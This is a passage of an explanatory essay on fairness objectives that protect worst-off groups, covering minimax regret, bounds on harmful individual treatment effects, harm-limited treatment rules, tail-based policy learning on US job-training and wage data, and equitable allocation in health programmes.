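In an example from Agarwal and Zhang, a model must predict the same number for everyone in two groups. Everyone in group A has a value of 0.1. In group B, half the people have 0 and half have 1, so even the best prediction has a mean squared error of 0.25. The model can predict either 0.3 or 0.6.

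| Prediction | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO selects 0.6, which reduces group B's loss by 0.03 and raises group A's by 0.21. Minimax regret selects 0.3. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applies minimax regret to real data by fitting a separate model to each labelled group to estimate its best loss, then training one model for all groups to minimize the highest regret.

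Regret can also show losses of wellbeing that the tail average doesn't, such as a fall from 7.0 to 6.1 for the 50 people in the running example. A group's regret under a policy is how much worse off it is than under the better of the two policies for that group. The change has a regret of 0.9 for the 50, while keeping the current policy has a regret of 0.3 for the majority. Minimax regret would therefore favor keeping the current policy, but only if a label identified the 50.

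Its main weakness is that it ignores how badly off a group is in absolute terms. Agarwal and Zhang give a second example, shown here with a small difference of 0.01 between models 2 and 3 for group A.

| Model | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

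Minimax regret selects model 2, which has a loss 0.01 lower than model 3's on group A but more than twice as high on group B. Group DRO selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Model 1 causes the problem because its perfect performance on group A sets a standard that no acceptable model comes near.

Regret also compares a group's loss only with the best loss achievable from the recorded data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* proves that if two groups of patients come from the same population, and one has had all the other's medical tests plus some more, the best achievable loss for the group with more tests is no higher than the other group's. A group with few tests can therefore have a high loss and no regret, and an analyst who looks only at regret would miss that more tests might help these patients.

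The best achievable loss is also hard to estimate for small groups. The same study estimates it by training models on part of a group's data and testing them on the rest, then lowers the estimate to allow for uncertainty. For a hospital with 123 patients, the estimate fell from 0.237 to 0.027 after this adjustment. When each hospital's model could use only its own set of measurements, the method's worst-group loss was 0.635, slightly higher than the alternatives' 0.626 to 0.633. On a survey of 17,005 US adults, again with separate measurements for each group, its worst-group loss was 0.590, lower than the alternatives' 0.622 to 0.696.

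### Raising a tail average without helping anyone

A planner or an algorithm that is rewarded for a high measured tail average can raise it without improving anyone's life, for example by narrowing the spread of the reports. Suppose again that everyone's true score is 6 and the error has a standard deviation of 1.5. If a new version of the survey nudges people towards the middle, so that each report moves halfway to 6, the average of the lowest tenth rises from 3.4 to 4.7. The overall mean stays at 6, so it does not reveal the change. Switching from one report per person to an average of four has the same effect, even though it makes the measurement more accurate. A comparison between two policies is therefore fair only if both use the same questions and the same number of reports.

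Losing the people with low scores can also mislead the objective. In the running example, the change passes at α = 5% once 39 of the 50 harmed people have left, and the measured tail average rises to 6.3 if all 50 leave. Poor service can drive people away without anyone intending to cheat, but an optimizer that can influence who stays has a direct incentive to let low scorers leave.

Adding satisfied people also raises the tail average. Suppose the 50 stay and 1,000 new people join with scores of 8. The worst-off 5% is now 100 people instead of 50, and the 50 added to it score 6.3, so the tail average rises from 5.0 to 5.65 although nobody's score has changed. With about 3,330 newcomers, it passes 6.0.

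People can also manipulate a tail average in the other direction. When α is 5%, each person in the worst-off group counts 20 times as much as they would in the mean. If 25 people who are really at 6 report 0 before the change, the mean falls only from 6.05 to 5.90, but the tail average falls from 6.0 to 3.0. A small organized group could use this to make a policy it dislikes look harmful, or to attract help that others need more.

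A fixed list of people, drawn up before the policy starts, prevents newcomers from diluting the tail and shows how many people have left, but not how they are doing. With 50 of 1,000 missing and α = 5%, the true tail average could be anywhere from 0, if they are all at the bottom of the scale, to 6.3, if they are doing at least as well as everyone else. Contacting ten of the missing people at random would narrow this range considerably. In the running example, all ten would report 5.0 if they answered without error, and the planner would have good reason to reject the change.

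## What changes when the target is wellbeing instead of prediction error?

A developer can compute a model's loss on every training example because the data include the right answer. A policy's effect on a person depends on how that person would have fared without it, which no dataset records. Planners can measure how people end up, but averaging the worst outcomes can miss people whom the policy makes much worse off. Planners can also estimate who loses, but they usually get a range instead of a single number. Most policies also have a limited budget, so a model's smaller errors may determine who goes without help while its largest errors do little damage.

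### Low scores and large losses

In the running example, the tail average shows the harm because the 50 people who lose also end up with the lowest scores. Suppose they instead start at 9.0 and fall to 7.0, while the other 950 people still rise from 6.0 to 6.3. Each person's score changes by the same amount as before.

| | The 50 fall from 7.0 to 5.0 | The 50 fall from 9.0 to 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean | +0.185 | +0.185 |
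| Mean score of the lowest-scoring 5% | 6.0 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 6.3 |
| Mean effect on the worst-affected 5% | −2.0 | −2.0 |

In the second case, the lowest-scoring 5% all belong to the majority before and after the change, so the tail average rises and the change passes. The result is the same with a smaller α or better measurement.

To protect the people a policy harms, an objective would have to use individual effects instead of scores:

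individual effect = outcome with the policy − outcome without it

The last row of the table shows the tail average of these effects, −2.0 in both cases. In contrast to the tail average of wellbeing, this measure misses people whose wellbeing is low but unaffected by the policy. Someone who would be at 2.0 with or without the policy has an effect of 0, so a policy that does nothing for the most miserable people looks harmless. A planner who prioritizes people with low wellbeing might accept the second version of the change, since the 50 are still better off than everyone else. A planner who wants to avoid harming people would reject both versions.

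### What an experiment can show

Surveying the same people before and after a policy change doesn't show whom the policy harmed. Someone's score may fall because of an illness that would have happened anyway, and people who give an unusually high answer the first time tend to give a lower one the next. Researchers therefore prefer randomized experiments, in which chance decides who gets the policy. The two groups are alike on average, so the difference between their mean scores is a fair estimate of the policy's average effect. But each participant is observed either with the policy or without it, so the experiment doesn't show the effect on any particular person.

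*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups of patients. In one, a drug helps 80% and harms 20%. In the other, it helps 60% and leaves the rest unaffected, so the average effect is the same. If half of the unaffected patients would do well anyway and half would do badly, then in both groups 20% of patients do well without the drug and 80% do well with it. An experiment would give the same results in both groups, although the drug harms a fifth of the patients in one and nobody in the other.

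The same problem arises with scores on a scale. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2023) describes two policies under which people's outcomes follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Switching policies might change nobody's outcome, or it might move the people at the top to the bottom, in which case the worst-affected tenth would lose 3.5 points on average. The data would look the same in both cases, however large the experiment was.

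Economists often compare the lowest tenth of outcomes under one policy with the lowest tenth under another. The two groups may contain different people, so the comparison can miss large individual losses. Kallus quotes two economists, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, who defend this comparison by arguing that policymakers should choose between whole distributions of outcomes. Kallus objects that this treats the policymaker as choosing between lotteries, when a concern for fairness should focus on what happens to individuals.

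### Bounds on the worst effects

Since the tail average of individual effects is unknowable, Kallus asks how far data can narrow it down. The method starts with τ(x), the average effect among people with covariates x. An experiment can estimate τ(x) by comparing people with similar records in the two groups. The upper bound is then

tail average of individual effects ≤ tail average of τ(x)

The left side is the mean effect on the worst-affected fraction α of people, however they are spread through the population. The right side covers only groups that covariates can describe, so it can't be lower than the left. If the right side is negative, the policy therefore harms some people, even if the covariates have no obvious connection to fairness.

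The bound's usefulness depends on how well the covariates predict who loses. In the example, suppose 100 people share a recorded trait, including 40 of the 50 who lose. The average effect on those 100 is −0.62, so the bound for α = 10% is −0.62. The true figure is −0.85, but the bound would still reveal the harm. If no covariate predicts who loses, the estimated effect is +0.185 for everyone, so the bound is +0.185 at every α, even though the worst-affected 5% lose 2.0 points each.

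A lower bound would show how much harm the covariates might not capture, but it requires an assumption about how much effects vary among people with the same records. For example, if nobody's effect is more than b points from the average for people with the same records, the tail average of effects is at most b points below the upper bound. But on a scale from 0 to 10, a value of b that is safe to assume may be too large to be useful.

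Another option is to limit the variance of the effects. When covariates predict nothing, Kallus's bound simplifies to

tail average of individual effects ≥ average effect − s × √((1 − α)/α)

where s is the standard deviation of individual effects. In the example the variance is about 0.25, so s is about 0.50. For α = 5% the square root is 4.36, and the lower bound is 0.185 − 2.185 = −2.0, which is exactly right.

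But an experiment can't reveal that variance either. It equals

s₀² + s₁² − 2ρs₀s₁

where s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of scores without and with the policy, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. An experiment can measure s₀ and s₁, which are 0.65 and 0.15 here. It can't measure ρ, because nobody has both scores. In the example ρ is 1, since the same 50 people have the highest scores either way. An analyst who doesn't know this has to allow for ρ = −1, which raises the variance to 0.65 and lowers the bound to −3.3. All the analyst can then conclude from the means and variances is that the average effect on the worst-affected 5% lies between −3.3 and +0.185.

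Even the upper bound is hard to estimate. An obvious method is to predict everyone's effect and average the lowest predictions, but some of those predictions are low only because of estimation error, so the result exaggerates the harm. Kallus's method works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the participants into several parts, and set one aside.
2. Use the others to learn how effects vary with covariates.
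3. In the part set aside, find the people whose predicted effects fall in the lowest α.
4. Estimate the average effect on those people from their actual outcomes, and repeat the process for each part.

If the predictions are poor, step 3 selects the wrong people. Their average effect still can't be lower than that of the worst-affected group of the same size. In a randomized experiment, the result is therefore still a valid upper bound on the worst-affected group's average effect, apart from sampling error, though it may be too optimistic.

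### A study of French job counselling

Kallus applied the method to a randomized experiment with unemployed people in France. Participants received either the standard public employment service, intensive counselling from a public agency, or a similar counselling programme from private agencies. Kallus considered a hypothetical switch from private to public counselling, with finding work within six months as the outcome. The covariates included age, education, experience, number of children, national origin, region and salary target.

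On average, the switch would raise the share of people who found work by 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). A policymaker might well approve it, especially if the public programme were cheaper. But the upper bound on the tail average was below zero for α as large as 56%, at 90% confidence. This means that a group defined by covariates and containing 56% of participants would, on average, be less likely to find work after the switch.

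The figure is an average for the group, so it does not mean that the switch would harm 56% of people. Many of the group's members could be unaffected or gain. If the average effect on all participants really is +1.22 points, the switch can harm at most 49.4% of them, because the people it helps must outnumber the people it harms.

The result also depended on which covariates Kallus used. With only age, African national origin, living in the Paris region and having dropped out of high school, the method detected no significant harm, so a planner who knew only those four facts about each person would have had no evidence against the switch. Averaging the lowest predicted effects directly, by contrast, greatly overstated the harm and gave misleadingly narrow confidence intervals.

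Lower bounds on the tail average depended on the assumed correlation between a person's outcomes under the two programmes. When Kallus assumed a perfect correlation among people with the same covariates, the lower bound was very close to the upper bound. Weaker correlations would allow more harm.

Kallus does not say what kind of people made up the 56%, but suggests ways to find out, such as checking how many belong to disadvantaged groups or fitting a simple rule that describes them. Knowing who they are could help a planner design a better programme, or keep the private one for those it suits. The outcome measured was employment, which Kallus treats as equivalent to wellbeing for the purpose of the analysis, but a person can find a job quickly and be unhappy in it.

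### How many people does a policy harm?

For outcomes that are simply good or bad, such as having a job or not, a policy can harm a person in only one way, by turning a good outcome into a bad one. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest possible range for the share of people harmed. Let g₀(x) and g₁(x) be the shares of people with covariates x who have a good outcome without and with the policy. Then

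mean of max(g₀(x) − g₁(x), 0) ≤ share harmed ≤ mean of min(g₀(x), 1 − g₁(x))

If a policy lowers the share of people with covariates x who have good outcomes, the share it harmed must be at least as large as the drop. The share harmed can't exceed either the share who would have a good outcome without the policy or the share who would have a bad one with it, because harm requires both. If half of a website's users click on something under each of two designs, and nothing else is known about them, switching designs could harm anywhere from none to half of them.

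In the French data, the reported figures imply that about 25% of people found work under the private programme. Without covariates, the switch could therefore harm between 0% and about 25% of all participants. When Kallus added covariates, the range narrowed only slightly, but the lower limit and its entire confidence interval rose above zero, so some people must have been better off with private counselling. Kallus also considered a policy that gives each person whatever works best on average for people like them. This policy can still harm individuals, and except in special cases no amount of data can rule that out.

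When outcomes are scores, comparing the full distributions can reveal harm that averages hide. In the version of the example where the 50 people fall from 9.0 to 7.0, 95% of people score 8 or less without the policy and 100% do with it, so at least 5% must have been harmed. But if another 50 people also rose from 7.0 to 9.0, the top of the distribution would look the same with and without the policy. The share harmed could then be anything from 0% to 10%, and real survey scores overlap even more.

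Wu, Ding and colleagues show how an assumption about the correlation ρ between a person's two outcomes can narrow the range. Among people with the same covariates,

share harmed = g₀(1 − g₁) − ρ√(g₀(1 − g₀)g₁(1 − g₁))

In the drug example, g₀ is 0.2 and g₁ is 0.8, so the drug could harm up to 20% of patients. Assuming that ρ isn't negative reduces the limit to 4%. If an expert also knew that ρ was no higher than 0.1, the drug would harm at least 2.4% of patients, despite its large average benefit.

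Wu and colleagues consider a positive correlation between outcomes with and without treatment plausible in medicine, because a patient in good general health is likely to do better either way. But this assumption can fail when a hidden group reacts in the opposite way to everyone else. If a drug helps 80% of patients and harms 20%, the patients who do well with it are exactly those who would do badly without it, so the correlation is −1. Assuming a positive correlation would then lower the estimated maximum share of patients harmed to 4%, when the true share is 20%.

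### Policies that limit harm

Instead of measuring the harm a policy does, a planner can choose a policy that keeps it below a limit. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, look for the rule with the best average outcome among those that harm no more than a set share of the population. They proved that the best rule treats people with covariates x only if

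share helped > (1 + β) × share harmed

where both shares refer to people with those covariates. The number β is zero if the limit makes no difference, and it grows as the limit becomes stricter. With β = 1, for example, a treatment must help more than twice as many people as it harms. A drug that helps 60% and harms 40% would fail this test, while one that helps 80% and harms 20% would pass.

Since the share harmed is usually unknown, Wu and colleagues propose several ways to choose a value for it. The most cautious uses the highest possible share for each kind of person. Others assume that a person's two outcomes are independent given the covariates, or that they have at least a certain correlation. In simulations with 1,000 people, choosing treatments only by their average effect harmed about 15% of people, and 56% had a good outcome. Rules that capped harm at 5% reduced the share harmed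 to about 5%, while the share with a good outcome fell only to about 52%.

They also applied the method to records of 5,735 intensive care patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart within a day of admission. The outcome was survival for more than 30 days. A rule based on average effects would have given the catheter to 75% of patients and harmed well over 5%. The two most cautious rules would have given it to 38% to 40% of patients, about as many as the doctors did, but to different patients. The estimated survival rate was higher under these two rules than under the doctors' decisions, and the estimated harm rate was lower.

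This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the simulations. Doctors did not assign the catheters at random, so the results rely on the 50 recorded covariates capturing every important difference between patients who received a catheter and those who did not. The estimated survival rates also come from the same kind of statistical model that the method used to choose the rules.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, offer a stronger guarantee for randomized experiments. Their method treats a new person only if the data give enough evidence against the hypothesis that treatment would harm that person. Since the data contain no confirmed cases of harm, the method uses observable stand-ins, such as untreated people with good outcomes, whom the treatment might have harmed. The guarantee holds for experiments of any size, even if the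 model that predicts outcomes is wrong, as long as new people come from the same population as the participants. They tested the method on an AI-based intervention designed to weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

These limits cap the share of people harmed, but they do little to restrict who is harmed or how much those people lose. In the running example, the harmed group is exactly 5% of the population, so the change would satisfy a 5% limit even though one group bears all the harm. A 1% limit would rule the change out, but only if we could tell from the data that it harms more than 1% of people.

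Both methods also require each outcome to be classed as good or bad, and for life satisfaction the choice of cut-off can hide the harm completely. If a good outcome means a score of at least 7, the 50 people who fall from 9.0 to 7.0 don't count as harmed, because both scores are good. If the cut-off is 8, all 50 count as harmed. For outcomes on a scale, Wu, Jiang and Luo suggest also limiting the total amount of harm. In the example, the total harm is 100 points, or 0.1 per person in the whole population. Another 2026 study, *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, extends harm limits to choices among more than two treatments.

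The problem is easier if harm is a separate event that doctors can record. Wu, Jiang and Luo describe Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis, which reduced deaths in a trial of 1,690 patients. A separate analysis linked it to a 1.5% increase in serious bleeding. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011, after a later trial failed to show that it improved survival. Researchers can count cases of bleeding in both groups of a trial, so they can estimate how much more common a policy would make them. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026) develops a method that maximizes a main outcome while limiting an adverse event. A fall in life satisfaction is harder to limit, because a low score doesn't show whether the policy caused it.

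### Limited budgets and the cost of errors

A fixed budget creates a conflict between groups that is often absent in prediction. A network that learns to recognize waterbirds on land doesn't have to get worse at recognizing them on water, and in the tests by Sagawa and colleagues, large gains for the worst group lowered average accuracy by only a few points. But a job centre with 100 counselling places can give ten more to a hidden group only by taking ten from other people. If a place raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points in the hidden group and by 1.0 among everyone else, moving ten places lowers total life satisfaction by 8 points.

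Budgets also change which errors matter. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) gives the example of an emergency room with a scarce treatment and two kinds of patient. The first kind have outcomes that are very hard to predict, but they almost never need the treatment. The second kind are easier to predict but differ widely in how much they need it. Under a robust objective based on prediction error, the worst case is a day when most patients are of the first kind, but almost any decision about the treatment would be fine that day. Decisions are harder on a day with many patients of the second kind, when small errors determine who goes without treatment.

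Ren and colleagues measure decision loss, which is how much worse an allocation is than the best one possible with perfect predictions. This loss depends on everyone who needs help at the same time. Overestimating one person's need may do no harm when places are plentiful, but may push out someone in greater need when places are scarce. The uncertainty set therefore has to cover changes in who arrives together as well as in how common each kind of person is.

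They tested the idea on US census data, using models that predicted employment or income and a planner who used the predictions to choose whom to help in each state. For each model, they searched for the mix of people that would maximize its prediction error and the mix that would maximize its decision loss. In one task, the model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the planner had a fixed number of programme places. The decision loss under the mix that was worst for accuracy was 14% of the loss under the mix that was worst for decisions. A planner who tested the model only against the first mix would have greatly underestimated how large the decision loss could be.

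The two searches also put weight on different people. When the model predicted income, the worst case for prediction error emphasized people whose incomes the model got badly wrong, including high earners. The worst case for a planner handing out money to raise welfare gave little weight to people whose actual and predicted incomes were both high, however large the error, because they were unlikely to receive money anyway. Even a small change to the planner's task, such as making a place cost more for people with more years of education, could change the worst case.

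Ren and colleagues could compute decision loss because the census records people's employment and income. Most of their measures credit a planner for reaching people in need, whether or not the help works. A planner who wants to improve wellbeing needs to know how much each person would gain from a place in a program, and the people in greatest need would not always gain the most.

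## What happens when public programmes are chosen for the worst-off share?

Planners can use trial data to choose a rule for who gets a treatment, which economists call policy learning. The usual goal is the highest average outcome, but planners can also use the same data to find the rule with the highest tail average. In a test on a US job-training programme, the rule chosen for the lowest-earning quarter raised that quarter's estimated earnings by 17% compared with the rule chosen for the average, but everyone else lost far more than the lowest quarter gained.

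### From trial data to a rule

A trial can reveal the tail average of outcomes, although no trial can reveal the tail average of individual effects. It shows how outcomes are distributed with and without the treatment for each kind of person. A planner can combine these distributions to work out how outcomes would be distributed under any treatment rule based on covariates, and then take the mean of the lowest fraction α of outcomes.

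A rule can treat some people and not others, which gives the planner more options than a yes-or-no decision. Suppose again that 100 people in the running example share a recorded trait, including 40 of the 50 whom the change harms. With α = 20%, the tail average is 6.0 if nobody gets the new policy and 5.98 if everybody does. If only the 900 people without the trait get it, the tail average is 6.15, and the mean is 6.30 instead of the 6.24 it would be if everybody got it. Ten people still lose two points each, because nothing on record distinguishes them from the majority.

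Even when a treatment helps people on average, a rule chosen to raise the mean can differ from one chosen to raise the lowest outcomes. Fan and colleagues simulate a treatment that, for one kind of person, raises the mean outcome from 20.5 to 21 but also raises the standard deviation from 1 to 3. The mean-maximizing rule treats these people. But the lowest tenth of them would average 18.7 without the treatment and 15.7 with it, so a rule chosen for the lowest tenth of the population leaves them untreated. Compared with the mean-maximizing rule, it produces fewer very low and very high outcomes.

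If any rule is allowed, the one that maximizes the mean treats people with covariates x whenever the average effect on them is positive. The rule for the worst-off share α treats them whenever treatment reduces the expected amount by which their scores fall below η, the highest score in that share. Since η depends on the rule, the planner has to find both together.

### Estimating the best rule

Fan and colleagues make two main assumptions. Among people with the same covariates, whether someone received the treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Every kind of person must have had a real chance of receiving it and of not receiving it. A randomized trial satisfies both assumptions. The method also assumes that treating one person doesn't affect another, which is less certain for a large training programme whose graduates compete with others for jobs.

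The estimate has five steps:

1. Split the participants at random into several parts.
2. For each part, use the other parts to predict each person's chance of treatment and expected shortfall below η, with and without treatment.
3. For a given rule, correct these predictions using the actual outcomes of people who happened to receive what the rule would have given them. A correction counts for more if that treatment was rare among similar people.
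4. Average the results to estimate the tail average under that rule and threshold.
5. Search for the rule and threshold with the highest estimate.

The correction in step 3 makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the predictions. The planner also has to limit the search to reasonably simple rules, because a very flexible rule could fit chance patterns in the data.

### The job-training results

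Fan and colleagues applied the method to data on 9,223 applicants for training under the US Job Training Partnership Act. A randomized study had offered two thirds of them training and help with finding work, and recorded their earnings over the next 30 months. The rules offered training to people based only on whether a weighted sum of their years of education and earlier earnings was above a cut-off. People could decline the offer.

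The table shows estimated mean earnings in dollars. Each row covers a different share of people, starting from the lowest earners. Each of the last six columns gives earnings under the rule chosen to do best for one of those shares.

| Lowest-earning share | Offer to nobody | Offer to all | Rule for 25% | Rule for 30% | Rule for 40% | Rule for 50% | Rule for 80% | Rule for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
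| 25% | 377 | 451 | 531 | 525 | 501 | 495 | 467 | 453 |
| 30% | 696 | 839 | 899 | 918 | 909 | 897 | 862 | 843 |
| 40% | 1,648 | 1,947 | 1,945 | 2,021 | 2,038 | 2,035 | 1,993 | 1,964 |
| 50% | 2,981 | 3,419 | 3,331 | 3,485 | 3,522 | 3,525 | 3,493 | 3,460 |
| 80% | 8,672 | 9,522 | 9,146 | 9,451 | 9,552 | 9,588 | 9,662 | 9,609 |
| Everyone | 15,241 | 16,520 | 15,773 | 16,093 | 16,232 | 16,266 | 16,404 | 16,673 |

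Applicants received offers 35% of the time under the rule for the lowest quarter and 51% of the time under the rule for the lowest 30%. Under the rules for the lowest 40%, 50% and 80%, between 82% and 87% of applicants received offers.

The rule chosen for the mean was hardly better for the lowest quarter than offering everyone a place. The lowest quarter earned about 15% less under it than under the rule chosen for them, and 12% less under the rule for the lowest 80%. The rule for the lowest quarter reduced mean earnings by only 5.4%. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend an α of 25% or 30% to planners who want more equality, because those two rules came within about 5.5% of the best result in every row.

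These percentages understate the cost of the rule for the lowest quarter, because that quarter earned so little. Compared with the rule for the mean, this rule gives each person in the lowest quarter $78 more, or $19.50 per applicant, but lowers mean earnings by $900 per applicant. Everyone else therefore loses about $47 for each dollar the lowest quarter gains. The rule for the lowest 30% keeps nearly all of that gain and reduces the loss to about $33 per dollar.

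The choice of α also matters within the lower half. The lowest-earning half would average $3,331 under the rule chosen for the lowest quarter, but $3,419 if everyone got an offer. A planner who cares about the lower half but sets α at 25% would therefore do better without targeting. As a possible safeguard, Fan and colleagues suggest allowing only rules that don't increase the share of people below any earnings level, compared with a baseline.

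The gain for the lowest quarter is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the $531 is $439 to $622, or $146 to $915 if the calculation allows for several rules being equally good. Searching for the best rule also tends to pick one that did well partly by luck. When Fan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data modelled on the programme, it overestimated the lowest quarter's earnings by an average of $44 with samples of 10,000. Some of the $78 could therefore be luck, though the error may be a different size in the real data, where the lowest quarter earned about half as much as in the simulation.

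This study measures earnings, not wellbeing. People who earned about $500 in two and a half years had hardly any paid work, but some may have been studying, caring for children or living on a partner's income. The tail average would count them among the worst off even if they were content, and would leave out a well-paid person who was miserable. It also does not depend on how earnings are distributed within the tail, so moving $100 from someone near the top of the lowest quarter to someone with no earnings would leave it unchanged.

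### More tail-based rules from 2026

People often choose a treatment themselves, which makes its effect harder to estimate. In *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, Burgh and Melo (2026) address this using data on the education and 1976 hourly wages of 3,010 young American men. Men who finished college might have earned more anyway, so Burgh and Melo use the variation in who went that comes from whether a man's home county had a four-year college. They then ask which men a planner should subsidize through college if there is money for at most half of them.

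| | Rule for the mean | Rule for the lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log wage, everyone | 6.888 | 6.812 |
| Mean log wage, lowest quarter | 6.277 | 6.448 |
| Black men subsidized | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| Other men subsidized | 39.9% | 34.8% |
| Southern men subsidized | 56.0% | 78.8% |
| Men elsewhere subsidized | 45.9% | 30.5% |

The second rule raises the typical wage in the lowest quarter by about 19% and lowers the typical wage overall by about 7%. It gives nearly every Black man a subsidy, although race is not part of the objective. Burgh and Melo present this as an example of how concern for the worst-off can become concern for a recognizable group.

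The result is limited evidence about hidden groups, because the rule could use race as a covariate. The study also identifies the worst-off by the average wage predicted for each kind of man, so someone with a promising record and a very low wage doesn't count as badly off. The estimated gains are also hard to believe, since they imply that a degree would almost triple Black men's wages. Burgh and Melo acknowledge that living near a college only weakly predicts finishing a degree in these data, which makes such estimates unreliable.

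Burgh and Melo also analysed data from the job-training study and found that focusing on the tail had no effect on the choice of rule. Fan and colleagues found otherwise, possibly because their method counts each person's actual earnings instead of predicted averages.

*Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* by Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026) presents a method that can optimize for a wider range of goals, including the tail average. One of its examples is a hospital that must decide which patients get extra care after discharge. A few patients account for a large share of unplanned readmissions, so the hospital might minimize the average number of days the worst-affected patients spend back in hospital.

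For the job-training data, Ai and colleagues used a different measure, mean earnings divided by their standard deviation. They also required the rule to favour people with less education and lower earlier earnings. Compared with a rule chosen for the mean, theirs lowered mean earnings by 0.42% and the standard deviation by 0.88%. The effect is small, and a lower standard deviation may mean only that fewer people have very high earnings. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) covers two other goals, maximizing a low percentile of outcomes and keeping one above a set floor. Unlike the tail average, a percentile doesn't reflect how badly off the people below it are.

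### Planning for groups over time

All these rules make a single decision about each person, but many health programmes decide every week or month whom to help. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, model this as a "restless bandit". Each patient is in one of a few states, such as being engaged with the programme but having high blood sugar. In each round the planner can help only a fixed number of patients, and everyone's state may change whether or not they get help. The standard approach ranks patients by the long-term benefit of helping them and helps those at the top, so patients who respond slightly less well may never get help.

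Killian and colleagues instead maximize the average result of the group that does worst. They start with no interventions and calculate each group's expected result. They then give one intervention to the group with the lowest result, recalculate, and repeat until the budget runs out. They call this "water filling" because it always raises the lowest level first. Within each group, help still goes to the patients who would benefit most.

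They also consider maximizing the product of the groups' results, known as Nash welfare, which is a compromise between maximizing the total and maximizing the minimum. In one example, a planner divides two interventions between two groups. With b interventions, the first group's result is 2b + 1 and the second's is 4(b + 1).

| Objective | Interventions for each group | Results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
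| Highest total | 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 |
| Highest product | 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 |
| Highest minimum | 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 |

The maximin rule works poorly when the worst-off group barely responds to help, because most of the budget then goes to that group and achieves little. This happened in one of the simulations when the budget was large.

In their summary, Killian and colleagues report outcomes three to five times more balanced across groups, with little loss in the total. They measure balance with the Gini index, which is 0 when every group has the same average result. The improvement varied between simulations. In a model of a telephone health programme for mothers, outcomes were two to four times more balanced, and the total fell by at most 15%. In a model of diabetes care, the maximin rule made outcomes 1.5 times more balanced when only blood sugar counted and 2.5 times more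 balanced when blood sugar and staying in the programme counted equally, with almost no change in the total in either case.

These figures all come from simulations in which the planner knows how each patient is likely to respond. The groups were also fixed in advance, for example as six combinations of age band and sex in the diabetes model. Like group DRO, the method therefore offers no specific protection to a hidden group within one of these predefined groups.

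### Is finding the worst-off the bottleneck?

Public agencies already use predictions to decide whom to help first. Wisconsin launched a system in 2012 to identify students at risk of not graduating, and employment services in many countries test or use models that predict long-term unemployment. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) describes these systems as ways of finding the people in greatest need.

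Ranking people by need is different from maximizing a tail average. Suppose a job centre has one counselling place for two people with life satisfaction of 2.0 and 3.0, and counselling would raise only the second person's score. A centre that ranks by need would give the place to the first person, while one that maximizes the average of the two would give it to the second. The tail-based results described above come from past data and simulations, not from programmes that allocate help this way.

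A programme that ranks people by need can find more of the worst-off by improving its predictions or by screening more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two with the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = extra share of the worst-off found by screening more people ÷ extra share found by predicting better

R² measures the quality of predictions as the share of the variation in outcomes that they explain. If the ratio is 2, a given increase in screening finds twice as many additional people as the same increase in R². Screening more is then the better investment as long as it costs less than twice as much as improving the predictions.

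Suppose a planner is looking for the worst-off 20%, can screen 20% of people and has predictions with an R² of 0.25. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves, the planner finds about 44% of the worst-off. Screening 30% of people instead would find about 58%, while raising R² to 0.35 would find about 49%. Before rounding, the gain from screening more people is about 2.5 times the gain from better predictions.

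Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that in this model, the ratio for small improvements is at least 1 under the conditions in which most programmes operate. This holds, for example, when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the share of people in need is between 3% and 50%, and screening capacity is no larger than that share. When capacity is very small, the ratio can be very high, because better predictions only change who fills a few places. Better predictions matter most when R² is close to 0, or when it is close to 1 and there is just enough capacity for everyone in need.

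They tested these conclusions on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model that predicted how long each person would be unemployed. Its R² was only 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening 10% of jobseekers found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% found 56%. To find at least three quarters, the employment service would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers.

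Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then compared screening another 10% of jobseekers with raising R² by 0.1. Consistent with the theory, screening more people found more of the long-term unemployed than improving prediction did when capacity was no larger than the share in need. If the service had been choosing people at random, improving prediction would have helped more once it could screen at least 10% of jobseekers. A decision tree that fits on a single sheet of paper found 1% to 8% fewer of the worst-off than the more complex model, and the service could close that gap by screening a few more people.

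The ratio does not measure how hard each improvement would be. Raising R² may require data that nobody has, while screening more people means hiring staff every year. Using the ratio also assumes that screening people who turn out not to need help does no harm beyond the cost.

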